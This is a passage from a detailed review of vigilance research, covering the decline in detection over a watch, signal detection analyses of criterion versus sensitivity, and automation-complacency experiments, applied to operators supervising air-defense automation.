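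Later work also complicated Adams's idea that making decisions protects the operator from the decline. An abstract in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* describes a simulation in which people monitored air traffic over three days. They had to notice altitude malfunctions and judge whether two aircraft at the same altitude on the same airway were in conflict. Their detection of conflicts declined during each day's session, although it improved from the first day to the third. Detection of malfunctions hardly declined.

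The two tasks required different kinds of decisions, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Adams's, though it looks like the reverse. Adams's participants noticed an F and then answered a question about it. In the FAA task, participants had to compare two aircraft before there was anything to notice. An operator who must recognize that a machine has misjudged a target has a job more like the FAA task.

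Other experiments on complex displays also disagree. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews in a 1993 book from the US National Research Council, contrasts the small declines Adams found with an experiment by Jerison, in which people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal. The chapter calls the problem "perplexing" because experimenters had both amplified and eliminated the decline by changing the complexity of the task.

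### One curve for 37 studies

The results were so scattered that it was reasonable to ask whether a typical decline existed. In 1972 Teichner looked for one by plotting the percentage of signals detected against time on watch for 37 studies of simple visual tasks. A single curve should fit all the studies if the differences between experiments were unimportant, but if no curve could be found, the data were too unreliable to predict how well anyone would perform.

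Teichner's first plot showed no clear pattern, and sorting the studies by signal rate, signal duration, prevalence or event rate did not help much. He decided that the problem was the starting level, which few experimenters had measured properly. As a substitute, he used each study's best reported score from the first 30 minutes and grouped the studies by that score in bands of ten percentage points.

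The groups then followed roughly parallel curves. Detection fell by about 10 points on average, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Only the lowest group, in which people initially detected 30 to 39% of signals, showed no decline. Losses varied widely between studies, with about as many above the average as below it.

Using the best of several early scores as a substitute for the starting level is a weakness. Scores fluctuate, so the best one is probably lucky, and later scores will tend to fall below it even if nothing has changed. This would exaggerate the decline. If people had already got worse before the experimenter recorded a first score, the method would instead understate it. Teichner also left the experiments with a sweeping clock hand off these curves because their losses were usually much larger. He admitted that his estimates of the starting level were "undoubtedly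 in large error" and that none of the studies really met his own standards. The 10 points are a rough average for simple laboratory tasks and should not be used to forecast what will happen at a particular console.

Teichner found only two acceptable sets of data from simulated radar. Neither showed a decline, though in one of them people started in the lowest band, so their performance had less room to drop.

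### The case against the laboratory

Some psychologists were not surprised that the radar simulations showed no decline. Around 1960 Elliott had objected that close simulations of radar or asdic (the British name for sonar) never produced the rapid early drop in performance that experimenters found with simple tasks. As Thackray and colleagues report his argument, performance sometimes worsened slowly over a two-hour watch but more often did not worsen at all.

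Friedhelm Nachreiner and Robert Mackie later made similar criticisms, and Adams returned to the subject in 1987. The critics mainly objected that laboratory signals were too faint, too frequent and meaningless to the person watching, and that participants had too little practice. Real watchkeepers also take informal breaks, which experimenters usually forbid.

The complaint about faint signals is well supported. In experiments by C. H. Baker that Teichner reviewed, participants watched a sweeping clock hand for brief pauses. When the pauses were very short, participants detected far fewer of them as the watch went on, but the decline was much smaller when the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. Designers can therefore prevent some of the decline by making signals brighter or keeping them on the screen longer.

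Signals that are too frequent bias the results the other way. Grier (2003) reports that signals usually make up 2 to 5% of events in laboratory tasks and may be even rarer in real work. Because people tend to miss more signals when they are rare, experiments with more realistic signal rates would probably produce more misses overall, whether or not the decline changed.

Practice seems to help, but how much depends on the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised for several hundred trials until they could detect some signals almost automatically. Their performance on those signals held steady, while tasks that needed deliberate effort showed the usual decline. An experienced operator may well recognize a familiar symbol automatically, but it is harder to see how anyone could get enough practice on a machine's rare and varied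 mistakes. In the FAA simulation, people got better at spotting conflicts from one day to the next, but their performance still declined within each day.

Laboratory participants also take informal breaks when the task allows it. If events arrive at regular intervals, people can rest between them. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, participants had to watch continuously and performed worse. This supports the critics' view that a chance to look away helps, though on a real watch it helps only if nothing important happens meanwhile or a colleague is covering the display.

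Field data could in principle settle whether the decline appears on working watches, but they are scarce because the signals a watchkeeper misses are seldom recorded. The RAF's count of radar contacts remains the strongest evidence of a decline among practised people doing work that mattered to them. For sonar and radar, the critics could cite realistic simulations but not operational records. Craig and Colquhoun reported a substantial fall in correct detections within a session in a 1977 study of industrial inspection, according to *The vigilance decrement*. They thought inspectors might be adjusting how often they responded to match how rare faults were, which would be a sensible adaptation and not a failure of attention.

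Peter Hancock took the criticism furthest in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), which calls the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm that treatment causes. He argues that experimenters make people monitor something they would never choose to watch, then mistake the result for a limit on human capacity. He prefers to speak of an increase in being "invigilant".

### Jobs that came to resemble the experiment

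In Wohleber's (2019) summary of the disagreement, Hancock blames the decline on features of laboratory displays that bore people and deprive them of control, and real workplaces may not share these features. Joel Warm, a leading vigilance researcher, and his colleagues had already answered part of this by arguing that automation is bringing such conditions into real workplaces, however good the display. Automation moves the operator from active control to supervisory control, in which a machine runs the process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed.

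The two positions are closer than they look. If being made to monitor causes the decline, then a job that consists of monitoring should cause it too. Hancock suggests that modern technical environments may create new psychological phenomena of this sort. An air defense crew that has to watch a machine is in much the same situation as the participant in Hancock's argument, and it makes little difference to the crew whether the decline comes from human nature or from the design of the job.

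A job's resemblance to an experiment is a reason to expect a decline, but the decline still has to be tested for. Wohleber cites a study of unmanned aircraft control by Gunn, Warm and colleagues that found one. However, automated jobs differ from the Clock Test in ways that help the operator. The machine can sound an alarm or keep a symbol on the screen, although no alarm will sound for the machine's own mistakes.

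### Four hours with little to do

A simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to supervisory control than the earlier display experiments. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four largely autonomous vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched a map and tracked any targets they found. Operators could suggest areas to search, approve new plans, identify targets and authorize the destruction of hostile ones.

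Hart made the work slow on purpose. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, there were four targets to find, and only one became available each hour. The software asked for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and the internet, while cameras recorded what they did. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

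The required tasks took up 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants found extra things to do and were busy with the simulation for 11.4% of the time. They gave the display their full attention for 34% of the session, watched it while doing something else for 22%, and ignored it for the remaining 44%, or about an hour and three-quarters. Full attention fell over the first hours, then levelled off between the third and fourth.

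It is less clear that performance suffered. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the published account of the study, reports that reaction times to the system's prompts generally became shorter over the four hours, even as attention declined. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% below the top performer, apparently by checking the display at regular intervals.

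MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* presented this as evidence that a little distraction makes operators perform better. The experiment cannot show that, because it had no comparison group without distractions. In Hart's analysis, more attentive people tended to score higher, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of conventional statistical significance. Hart had hoped to compare three levels of workload, but all three groups kept themselves about equally busy. She could therefore only compare people by how attentive they chose to be, and the most capable may have been able to spend more time on their phones without doing worse.

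The scoring also gave little weight to short delays when a target was available for a long time. Hart divided the time taken to find a target by the time it was available, so a two-minute delay on a target available for three hours would count for only about 1%, even though a missile engagement might last less than two minutes.

This difference in time pressure limits what either side can claim about air defense. The critics' best evidence comes from simulations in which the signal stayed available, and people whose attention had wandered nearly always got back to it. That is reassuring for a slow aircraft still far away, but much less so for a launch that the operator has seconds to stop. The RAF's patrols and many experiments with brief signals support those who expect a decline at work, but a modern console need not show its operator a faint echo that comes and goes. None of the simulations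 described here tested experienced crews who had gone weeks without seeing the machine make a mistake and then had a few seconds to catch one.

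## From 1963: whether watchkeepers come to see less or to report less

Until the early 1960s most experimenters counted hits and paid little attention to false alarms, which they put down to guessing. If a watcher reported some of the non-signals, they assumed that lucky guesses had also added some hits, and they lowered the hit rate to compensate. Donald Broadbent, who by then directed the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge, admitted at the 1961 vigilance symposium that he had assumed this himself. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he then described an experiment with Margaret Gregory that bore on their colleague Colquhoun's observation that false alarms had changed in step with hits in some of Colquhoun's studies. The Royal Navy had similar results.

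If false alarms were random guesses, there would be no reason for them to fall along with hits over a watch, whereas a rising cut-off would lower both. Broadbent and Gregory asked people how confident they were in their reports. A watcher who separates sure reports from unsure ones is in effect using two cut-offs, so a single session yields two pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. When hit rate is plotted against false-alarm rate, the pairs should lie on a straight line if false alarms are guesses, and on a bowed curve if the rates come from two overlapping bell curves, as signal detection theory assumes. The data fitted signal detection theory, not guessing. Broadbent told the symposium he strongly suspected that the decline over a watch, and the recovery after a rest, came from changes in the cut-off and not in d′.

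### Opposite answers in 1963

In a study Broadbent and Gregory published in 1963, people watched or listened for signals, with and without loud noise, and responded about once a minute or less. Over the watch, their criterion for reporting a signal became stricter, while d′, a measure of how well they could tell signals from non-signals, did not fall. But the hit rate did not fall either, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

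In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, in Canada, reported the opposite. Their participants watched a continuously moving clock hand for pauses of a fraction of a second. A continuous movement has no separate non-signals to count, so the experimenters marked the clock face at five-second intervals and told people to respond only as the hand passed a mark, which made 12 decisions a minute. d′ fell as the watch went on, both in this task and in a forced-choice version, in which willingness to report could not affect the score.

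*Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (Mackworth, 1965) reports results of this kind. In one group, hits fell from 70% in the first ten minutes of an hour to 44% in the last ten, while false alarms were 1.4% in both periods. This means d′ fell by about 0.7. If the watchers had only become stricter about reporting signals, their false alarms should have dropped to about 0.2%.

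Lapses are harder to rule out. If these people had stopped attending for a little over a third of the time, hits would have fallen just as far and false alarms would have dropped to 0.9%. There were only about 90 signal-free intervals in ten minutes, so the difference between 1.4% and 0.9% is less than half a false alarm per person. Forced choice does not settle the matter either, because someone who is not looking will also choose badly.

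Jane Mackworth did answer another objection. The false-alarm rates assumed that people made one decision every five seconds, but the pause lasted only about a fifth of a second, so they might have been deciding several times a second. In that case the rates were far too high. She put housewives in separate booths, let them respond whenever they saw a pause, and calculated d′ on both assumptions. The assumption greatly changed the level of d′ but usually had little effect on how far it fell. In one group d′ fell by 0.4 on both assumptions, and in another it fell by 0.65 or 0.86, depending on the assumption.

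Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds, or about 17 times a minute. The signals were slightly brighter flashes, which came at rates from one to three or four a minute. After every flash, participants pressed one of four keys to show whether they thought it was a signal and whether they were sure. Again d′ did not decline. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might fall only in tasks requiring difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate, in *The vigilance decrement*, think this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found that sensitivity fell in versions of their task with d′ from 1 to 3, and the Cambridge tasks lay in the middle of that range.

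The speed of events was a more likely cause of a fall in sensitivity (d′). When Jane Mackworth used brighter flashes as signals, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1968 she compared her continuous clock with the jumping pointer of Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, and d′ fell only on the continuous clock. The men who missed more double jumps in the 1940s may therefore have been as able as ever to tell a double jump from a single one.

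Jerison and Pickett, two American psychologists, proposed in 1963 that the watchkeeper's important decision was whether to attend to the display at all. Few researchers tried to measure lapses in attention separately for another half-century.

### Why the criterion becomes stricter

In an experiment published in 1969, Alan Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how common signals were. Every two seconds people saw a row of six disks, and the signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger. Signals made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. People who saw fewer signals had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and required more evidence before reporting a signal. Over the session, hits and false alarms both tended to fall, and the criterion became somewhat stricter, especially where signals were rare. Averaged over all the conditions, d′ did not change with time. Hits can decline even when signals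 are not very rare. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) reports a decline in a test of 56 people with signal probabilities of 10, 15 and 20%.

One explanation is that people begin a session expecting too many signals and then correct themselves. Craig and Colquhoun had already suggested this for industrial inspectors when Craig reviewed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for it. Participants at first reported more signals than there were, and the ratio of reports to signals then fell towards one.

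Training may create the false expectation. Instructors usually show trainees many signals in a short time, to teach them efficiently what a signal looks like. Gawron reports that newly trained operators had a smaller decrement if signals had been rare in training. She also describes a "vicious circle", in which watchers judge how common signals are partly by how often they report one. A strict watcher reports few, concludes that signals are rare, becomes stricter still and so misses more of the weak ones. Unlike Craig's correction, this process would not stop when the watcher's expectations matched reality.

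John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence twice. In 1970, he and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity and a smaller number that found one, mostly using Jane Mackworth's continuous clock. By 1977 he had about 30 more applications of the theory, roughly half from industry. He concluded that observers' criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter with time on watch, and that this frequently accounted for the whole decline in hits. He judged a loss of sensitivity "not very likely" with typical displays, and where d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

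A 20% fall in d′ would still be a substantial loss. If a watcher starts with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and the false alarm rate doesn't change, the hit rate would fall to about 66%.

### Fast events and a remembered standard

To find out which tasks produced the loss, Raja Parasuraman sorted published experiments, with Davies in 1977 and alone in 1979. He sorted them by whether people watched or listened, whether they monitored one source or several, how fast events came, and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. In a simultaneous task, the event itself contains everything needed for the judgement, such as two lights, one dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the watcher must compare the event with a standard held in memory, for example to notice that both lights are dimmer than usual.

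Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, which in practice meant at least 24 events a minute. Even then, it did not always fall. The sense used, whether sight or hearing, and the number of sources seemed to make no difference.

He then tested the claim with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people heard short bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard the tone every time and had to report when it was slightly louder. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one or two signals a minute respectively, so signals made up the same share of sounds at both speeds. Participants rated their confidence after every sound for three blocks of 15 minutes. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and speed, but d′ fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

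The two tasks differed in more than memory, because only one involved finding a tone in noise. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with two lights that flashed together 30 times a minute. One group looked for flashes in which both lights were dimmer, and had to remember the usual brightness to judge this. Another looked for one light dimmer than its neighbour, and a third for a small circle in the middle of one light. Hits fell in all three groups, but d′ fell only in the group that relied on memory.

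This was a neat solution to the disagreement of 1963, but memory may not have been what mattered. Klein and Feltmate point out that signals and non-signals were also more alike in the successive tasks. The brain responds less to a stimulus that keeps repeating, and a slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones before it. This habituation could make the louder tone harder to notice even if the listener remembered the standard perfectly.

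### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995 Judi See, Joel Warm and colleagues pooled 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that reported a measure of sensitivity for adults. They treated each experimental condition separately, which gave 138 results. For each, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided by a measure of random variation. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss of sensitivity. They concluded that people really did become worse at telling signals from non-signals, and in a much wider variety of tasks than Parasuraman had identified.

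They also distinguished sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, in which it is a particular letter or number. As the event rate rose from about 5 a minute to 60, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing to 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. In successive cognitive and simultaneous sensory tasks, faster events made the loss slightly smaller.

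When few events appear on a console, an operator who looks for a change in the brightness of an echo should lose little sensitivity. But comparing an aircraft's speed and height with a remembered rule for recognizing missiles is a successive cognitive task, and the analysis gives no reason to expect a slow pace to protect against a loss of sensitivity in such tasks.

The effect size of 0.73 was calculated by dividing by the error term for changes over time, which leaves out stable differences between people. That term is usually smaller than an ordinary standard deviation, so the effect looks larger than it would if calculated in the more common way. One condition had an effect of about 5, which helped to pull the average above the median. Neither the choice of divisor nor the extreme condition would produce a consistent loss where there was none, but a bias in the measures of sensitivity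 could.

### When false alarms cannot fall

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that the measurements were biased, making watchers who had become stricter about reporting signals appear to have lost sensitivity. A watcher who already makes almost no false alarms cannot make noticeably fewer, so the greater strictness shows up only as fewer detections.

In the table's hypothetical example, the watcher's true d′ stays at 4 while the cut-off moves from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations above the non-signal peak. Each period contains 100 non-signals. Almost all watchers would make no false alarms in either period, so the analyst applies a common correction and counts zero false alarms as half of one.

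| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms to expect | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| False alarms the analyst enters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True d′ | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Calculated d′ | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| True c | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Calculated c | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The calculation shows a loss of 0.5 in d′ that never happened and only about half of the real change in the criterion. More careful arithmetic would not help much, because the data contain too little information about false alarms. The experimenter would have to show this watcher about 740 non-signals to get one false alarm early in the session, and over 4,000 to get one later.

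This appears to happen with real data. In 2021, Luna and colleagues found an apparent loss of sensitivity in a large set of results from an attention test. When they grouped participants by their initial number of false alarms, the loss appeared only in those who had made almost none.

Researchers could make the task harder or encourage guessing until people produced enough false alarms to count. The psychologist Donald Norman once proposed this to Jerison. Jerison objected that having few false alarms was part of what defined a vigilance task, and that forcing the number up might remove what was worth studying. His objection also applies to much of the later work, in which signals are far more common and harder to identify than on a real watch.

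### Canaries, lobsters and four-legged animals

Thomson and his colleagues raised the number of false alarms by adding lures. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) describes the task. Words appeared one at a time, about 46 a minute, and participants responded to the names of four-legged animals, such as "llama" or "squirrel". In the standard version, each block of 100 words had 10 signals and 90 neutral words such as "apple". In the other version, lures replaced 10 of the neutral words. The lures were names of animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". Participants completed five blocks online in about 12 minutes.

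The usual calculation showed sensitivity falling and the criterion becoming stricter in both versions. Thomson and his colleagues then excluded the neutral words and compared signals only with lures, which drew enough false alarms for their rate to fall. The criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell. They concluded that many of the sensitivity losses reported in the literature might be changes in willingness to respond.

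Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that analyzing only lures and signals does not describe the whole decision, because adding lures makes three kinds of word, with three overlapping curves, two possible cut-offs and three measures of sensitivity. They also argued that processing so many neutral words could have used up the mental resources people needed to tell signals from lures. They further objected that the session was short, that participants could have done it anywhere and with anyone around, and that a task about word meanings might not represent tasks about brightness or loudness.

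Fraulini and colleagues accepted that low false-alarm rates distort d′, but noted that they distort measures of the criterion too. The table shows that this is correct, but it doesn't help the older evidence much. If neither measure is reliable near zero, an experiment with almost no false alarms can neither establish nor rule out a loss of sensitivity. The argument about neutral words also has a problem, because if those words had exhausted people's ability to tell signals from lures, the loss should have appeared in the comparison between signals and lures. The complaint about the setting was fairer, and the same five psychologists went on to test it.

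Claypoole and colleagues brought 130 students into a laboratory, had them switch off their phones and hand over their watches, and gave 67 of them the standard task and 63 the version with lures. Hits and false alarms fell over the session and responses slowed, much as they had online. The criterion became stricter, and sensitivity rose whether the researchers calculated it from all the words or from the lures alone. Perhaps people got better at recognizing the lures with practice, which would hide a small loss from other causes. Even so, the researchers had criticized the original study and defended the sensitivity loss, and they found no sign of it in their own replication.

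### A faulty measure and a better method

Many researchers had hoped to avoid the assumptions behind d′ by using another index, A′ ("A-prime"). It estimates sensitivity on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

In 2021, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles simulated watchers with a fixed d′ and showed that A′ falls when the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction. The watcher who goes from 85% hits and 2% false alarms to 70% and 0.5% keeps the same d′ of 3.1, but A′ drops from 0.96 to 0.92. In two experiments with the same attention test, separate groups had reported falls in A′ of only about 0.02. In the simulations, d′ was much more stable if the analyst added half a count to each type of response before calculating it. See and her colleagues included studies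 that used A′ in their pooled analysis, so some of their average effect may come from this fault, though nobody can tell how much without the original hit and false-alarm rates.

McCarley and Yamani used psychometric curves, which plot reports against signal strength, to separate the criterion, sensitivity and lapses in the same people. In the first such study, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, 99 young adults did a visual task. Their curves from the first and last blocks showed that they had become stricter about reporting a signal, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. This seemed to confirm that sensitivity could fall, and the floor on false alarms should not affect this method.

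That part of the result has not held up well. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) used the same method to reanalyze Luna's data from 553 people, who had to notice when an arrow was slightly out of its usual vertical position. The apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, and they found more lapses and a stricter criterion instead. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles and colleagues (2021) found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion. Their evidence for lower sensitivity was only "anecdotal", the statistical label for a result that barely favors one side.

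Gyles (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, added a fourth quantity, the guess rate, in two experiments with 102 and 192 people. Someone whose mind has wandered may still press a key, and over time people became less likely to guess that a signal was there. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses. Their study was preregistered, meaning they had fixed their analysis in advance.

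The largest experiment designed for these curves was meant to produce a loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, 356 people judged whether two small marks were further apart than a set distance. Flickering visual noise covered the marks, and a new pair appeared 40 times a minute, well above Parasuraman's threshold. People became stricter, lapsed more and guessed "signal" less often, but the results were decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The preprint also attributes the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

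Another approach is to require an answer to every event. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images, nine-tenths of them for 1.64 seconds and the rest for 2.04, and asked them to judge each as "short" or "long". Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion became steadily stricter and d′ did not change significantly. People also failed to answer more often, but this did not account for the change in the criterion. The design cannot detect every lapse, however, because an inattentive participant could keep pressing "short" out of habit and would look like one whose criterion had become stricter.

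Performance may decline less when people read numbers than when they look for faint marks. Gyles and colleagues showed people four three-digit readings at a time, 40 sets a minute, and asked whether they came from the higher of two overlapping ranges. One set in five was a signal. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses increased, but people estimated the average reading more accurately. These changes partly offset each other, and detection hardly declined. The task resembles work at a modern console more than most vigilance tasks do, although a night watch lasts much longer and has rarer signals.

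On balance, the evidence now favors a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses as the usual causes of the decrement. A true loss of sensitivity seems possible in some tasks, especially those with fast events and a remembered standard, but it is probably rarer and smaller than See and her colleagues thought. Klein and Feltmate still think it is a mistake to rule out such a loss for all tasks, and they want the classification of tasks repeated with measures that avoid the false-alarm problem. They seem right, since nearly all the recent experiments are short and most come from a few laboratories.

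### What each cause would require at a console

If operators lose sensitivity, the display needs to change. A designer could make signals brighter or longer-lasting, or follow Parasuraman's experiments and show the standard beside the thing to be judged, for instance by displaying an airliner's normal speed and height next to those of the aircraft in question.

Instructions and incentives can loosen a criterion that has become stricter. Experimenters have shifted the criterion during a watch by changing the penalties for errors, while d′ stayed the same. In the earlier example of a half-hour with 12 signals, persuading the watcher who had grown cautious to return to the original cut-off would gain about two hits but add about nine false alarms. Nine unnecessary reports may be a small nuisance if the operator's job is to find targets, but if the operator authorizes shots, each false alarm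 could mean firing at a friendly or civil aircraft. A commander might then prefer the stricter watcher.

An operator whose attention lapses needs relief from another operator, or something that brings attention back to the screen. A clearer symbol or a new instruction about when to report will not help while the operator is not looking. Lapses also cause operators to miss obvious signals as often as doubtful ones, whereas a stricter criterion for reporting mostly causes them to miss doubtful ones.

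A military organization could use that difference to find out which problem it has, by inserting simulated targets of varying clarity at different points in a watch and seeing which ones operators miss. If they miss only the faint ones, the criterion or the display is the likely problem, and the false-alarm rate would help show which. If they start to miss targets that a fresh operator never overlooks, they need relief. The test would be harder to arrange for operators whose job is to stop the machine's mistakes, because the organization would have to simulate convincing errors and grade them by how hard they are to recognize.

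## From 1983: supervising automation that rarely fails

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used vigilance research to argue that nobody can properly supervise a machine that seldom goes wrong. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She complained that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is to watch the automatic system and step in, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

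Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 report that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A fault in a reliable plant can occur at any time during a shift. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" for people to monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm with a sound has to do it. Someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, and she thought operators would not check it effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

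Mackworth's results do not support the word "impossible". Even after two hours, people on the Clock Test detected nearly three-quarters of the signals. That would be a poor standard for a chemical plant, but people missed more than half as many signals at the start of the watch as at the end. A faulty temperature reading may also stay on the gauge for minutes, and people missed very few of the lasting signals in the simulations by Adams and by Thackray and colleagues. But an operator in a reliable plant might wait months for a signal. The inference from the Clock Test to plant operators therefore goes well beyond the evidence, and operators could do better or worse than Mackworth's subjects did.

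The argument also mixes time on watch with two other causes of failure, trust in the machine and the rarity of faults. An operator who has just come on duty may not bother to look at a machine that has always worked. One who distrusts the machine may look constantly at first and then tire. Even an alert and suspicious operator may see something odd and dismiss it, because real faults are so rare that a harmless explanation is nearly always right. Experimenters have since studied all three causes, though not always separately.

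Bainbridge made another objection that does not depend on attention, so shorter watches would not resolve it. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the person should prevail when the two disagree.

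She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An air defense system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile gives no obvious sign that it has failed.

### Gauges that usually looked after themselves

Automation complacency means checking an automated system poorly because it has seemed reliable. Aviation safety analysts were using the word "complacency" to label incidents in the 1970s, but nobody had measured its effect on performance. Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier classified vigilance tasks by event rate and how much they relied on memory, set out to measure that effect at the Catholic University of America in Washington.

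*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a flight simulation in which 24 adults simultaneously kept a target centered with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

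For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Participants worked through four half-hour sessions, and the computer caught no malfunctions in the last 20 minutes.

People whose computer varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer was consistently reliable detected far fewer. The averages usually quoted are 82% and 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the next eleven. When the computer failed completely, the consistent group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

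The researchers could rule out several explanations. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the whole job by hand, and they responded equally fast. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better group had not detected more malfunctions by neglecting its other tasks. Surprisingly, people who had seven malfunctions to catch in each block did no better than people who had two, so the computer's consistency affected detection but its level of reliability, within this range, did not. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that people form a fixed idea of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop examining it.

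"Trust" is a slightly odd name for this, because the computer missed at least one malfunction in eight. But a malfunction that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds, so a person who seldom looked at the gauges would seldom learn that the computer had failed. The experimenters had also told participants at the start to focus on tracking and fuel management, although participants were still responsible for anything the computer missed. Everyone received this instruction, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups. It may explain part of the consistent group's low score, because some of its members may have been doing roughly what they thought the experimenters wanted.

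*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal account of this work, covers two experiments with 40 people in all. Automation with constant reliability had clearly harmed people's detection of failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

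This is quite unlike the decline on the Clock Test, where participants had nothing else to do. The difference between the groups also did not come from anyone getting steadily worse. One group rose to a high level of detection and the other stayed at a low one through four sessions, whereas Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest. So complacency of this kind seems to depend on having other work to do, and fresh operators can show it. In an air defense unit it would be more likely during a busy raid, with many tracks and a lot of radio traffic, than during a quiet night, when a decline over the watch is the greater worry. (How much Patriot crews trusted their system became an important question after the shootdowns of 2003.)

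A companion experiment in the 1992 report tested whether people notice odd behavior in automation that they are not working with directly. The computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly, for instance by letting the target drift or switching off a pump late. When asked afterwards, participants reported half of the lapses in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people and depends on memory as well as attention. Still, the lowest figure was for the most complicated task, the kind people most want to automate.

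### A single failure, early or late

Two failures in ten minutes is a lot compared with a machine that works for months. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either near the beginning or near the end. Some people only monitored the gauges, while others also had the tracking and fuel tasks. Those with all three tasks were less likely to notice the failure, and they missed it more often late in the session than early.

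This design is more realistic, but each person can contribute only one hit or one miss, so the result cannot distinguish a lapse from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. The cause of the late misses is also uncertain, because by the end of the session people had both watched for longer and seen the automation work correctly for longer. Boredom and growing trust would both make the late failure harder to catch.

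Resting operators and then returning them to the same machine could help separate the vigilance decrement from trust in the machine. Rest restored detection on the Clock Test, but there is little reason to think that it makes people less trusting. If rested operators missed the failure as often as tired ones, trust would be the better explanation. The answer matters to a commander because changing operators every half-hour would not help much if the relief operators trusted the machine just as much.

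### Two hours with four drones

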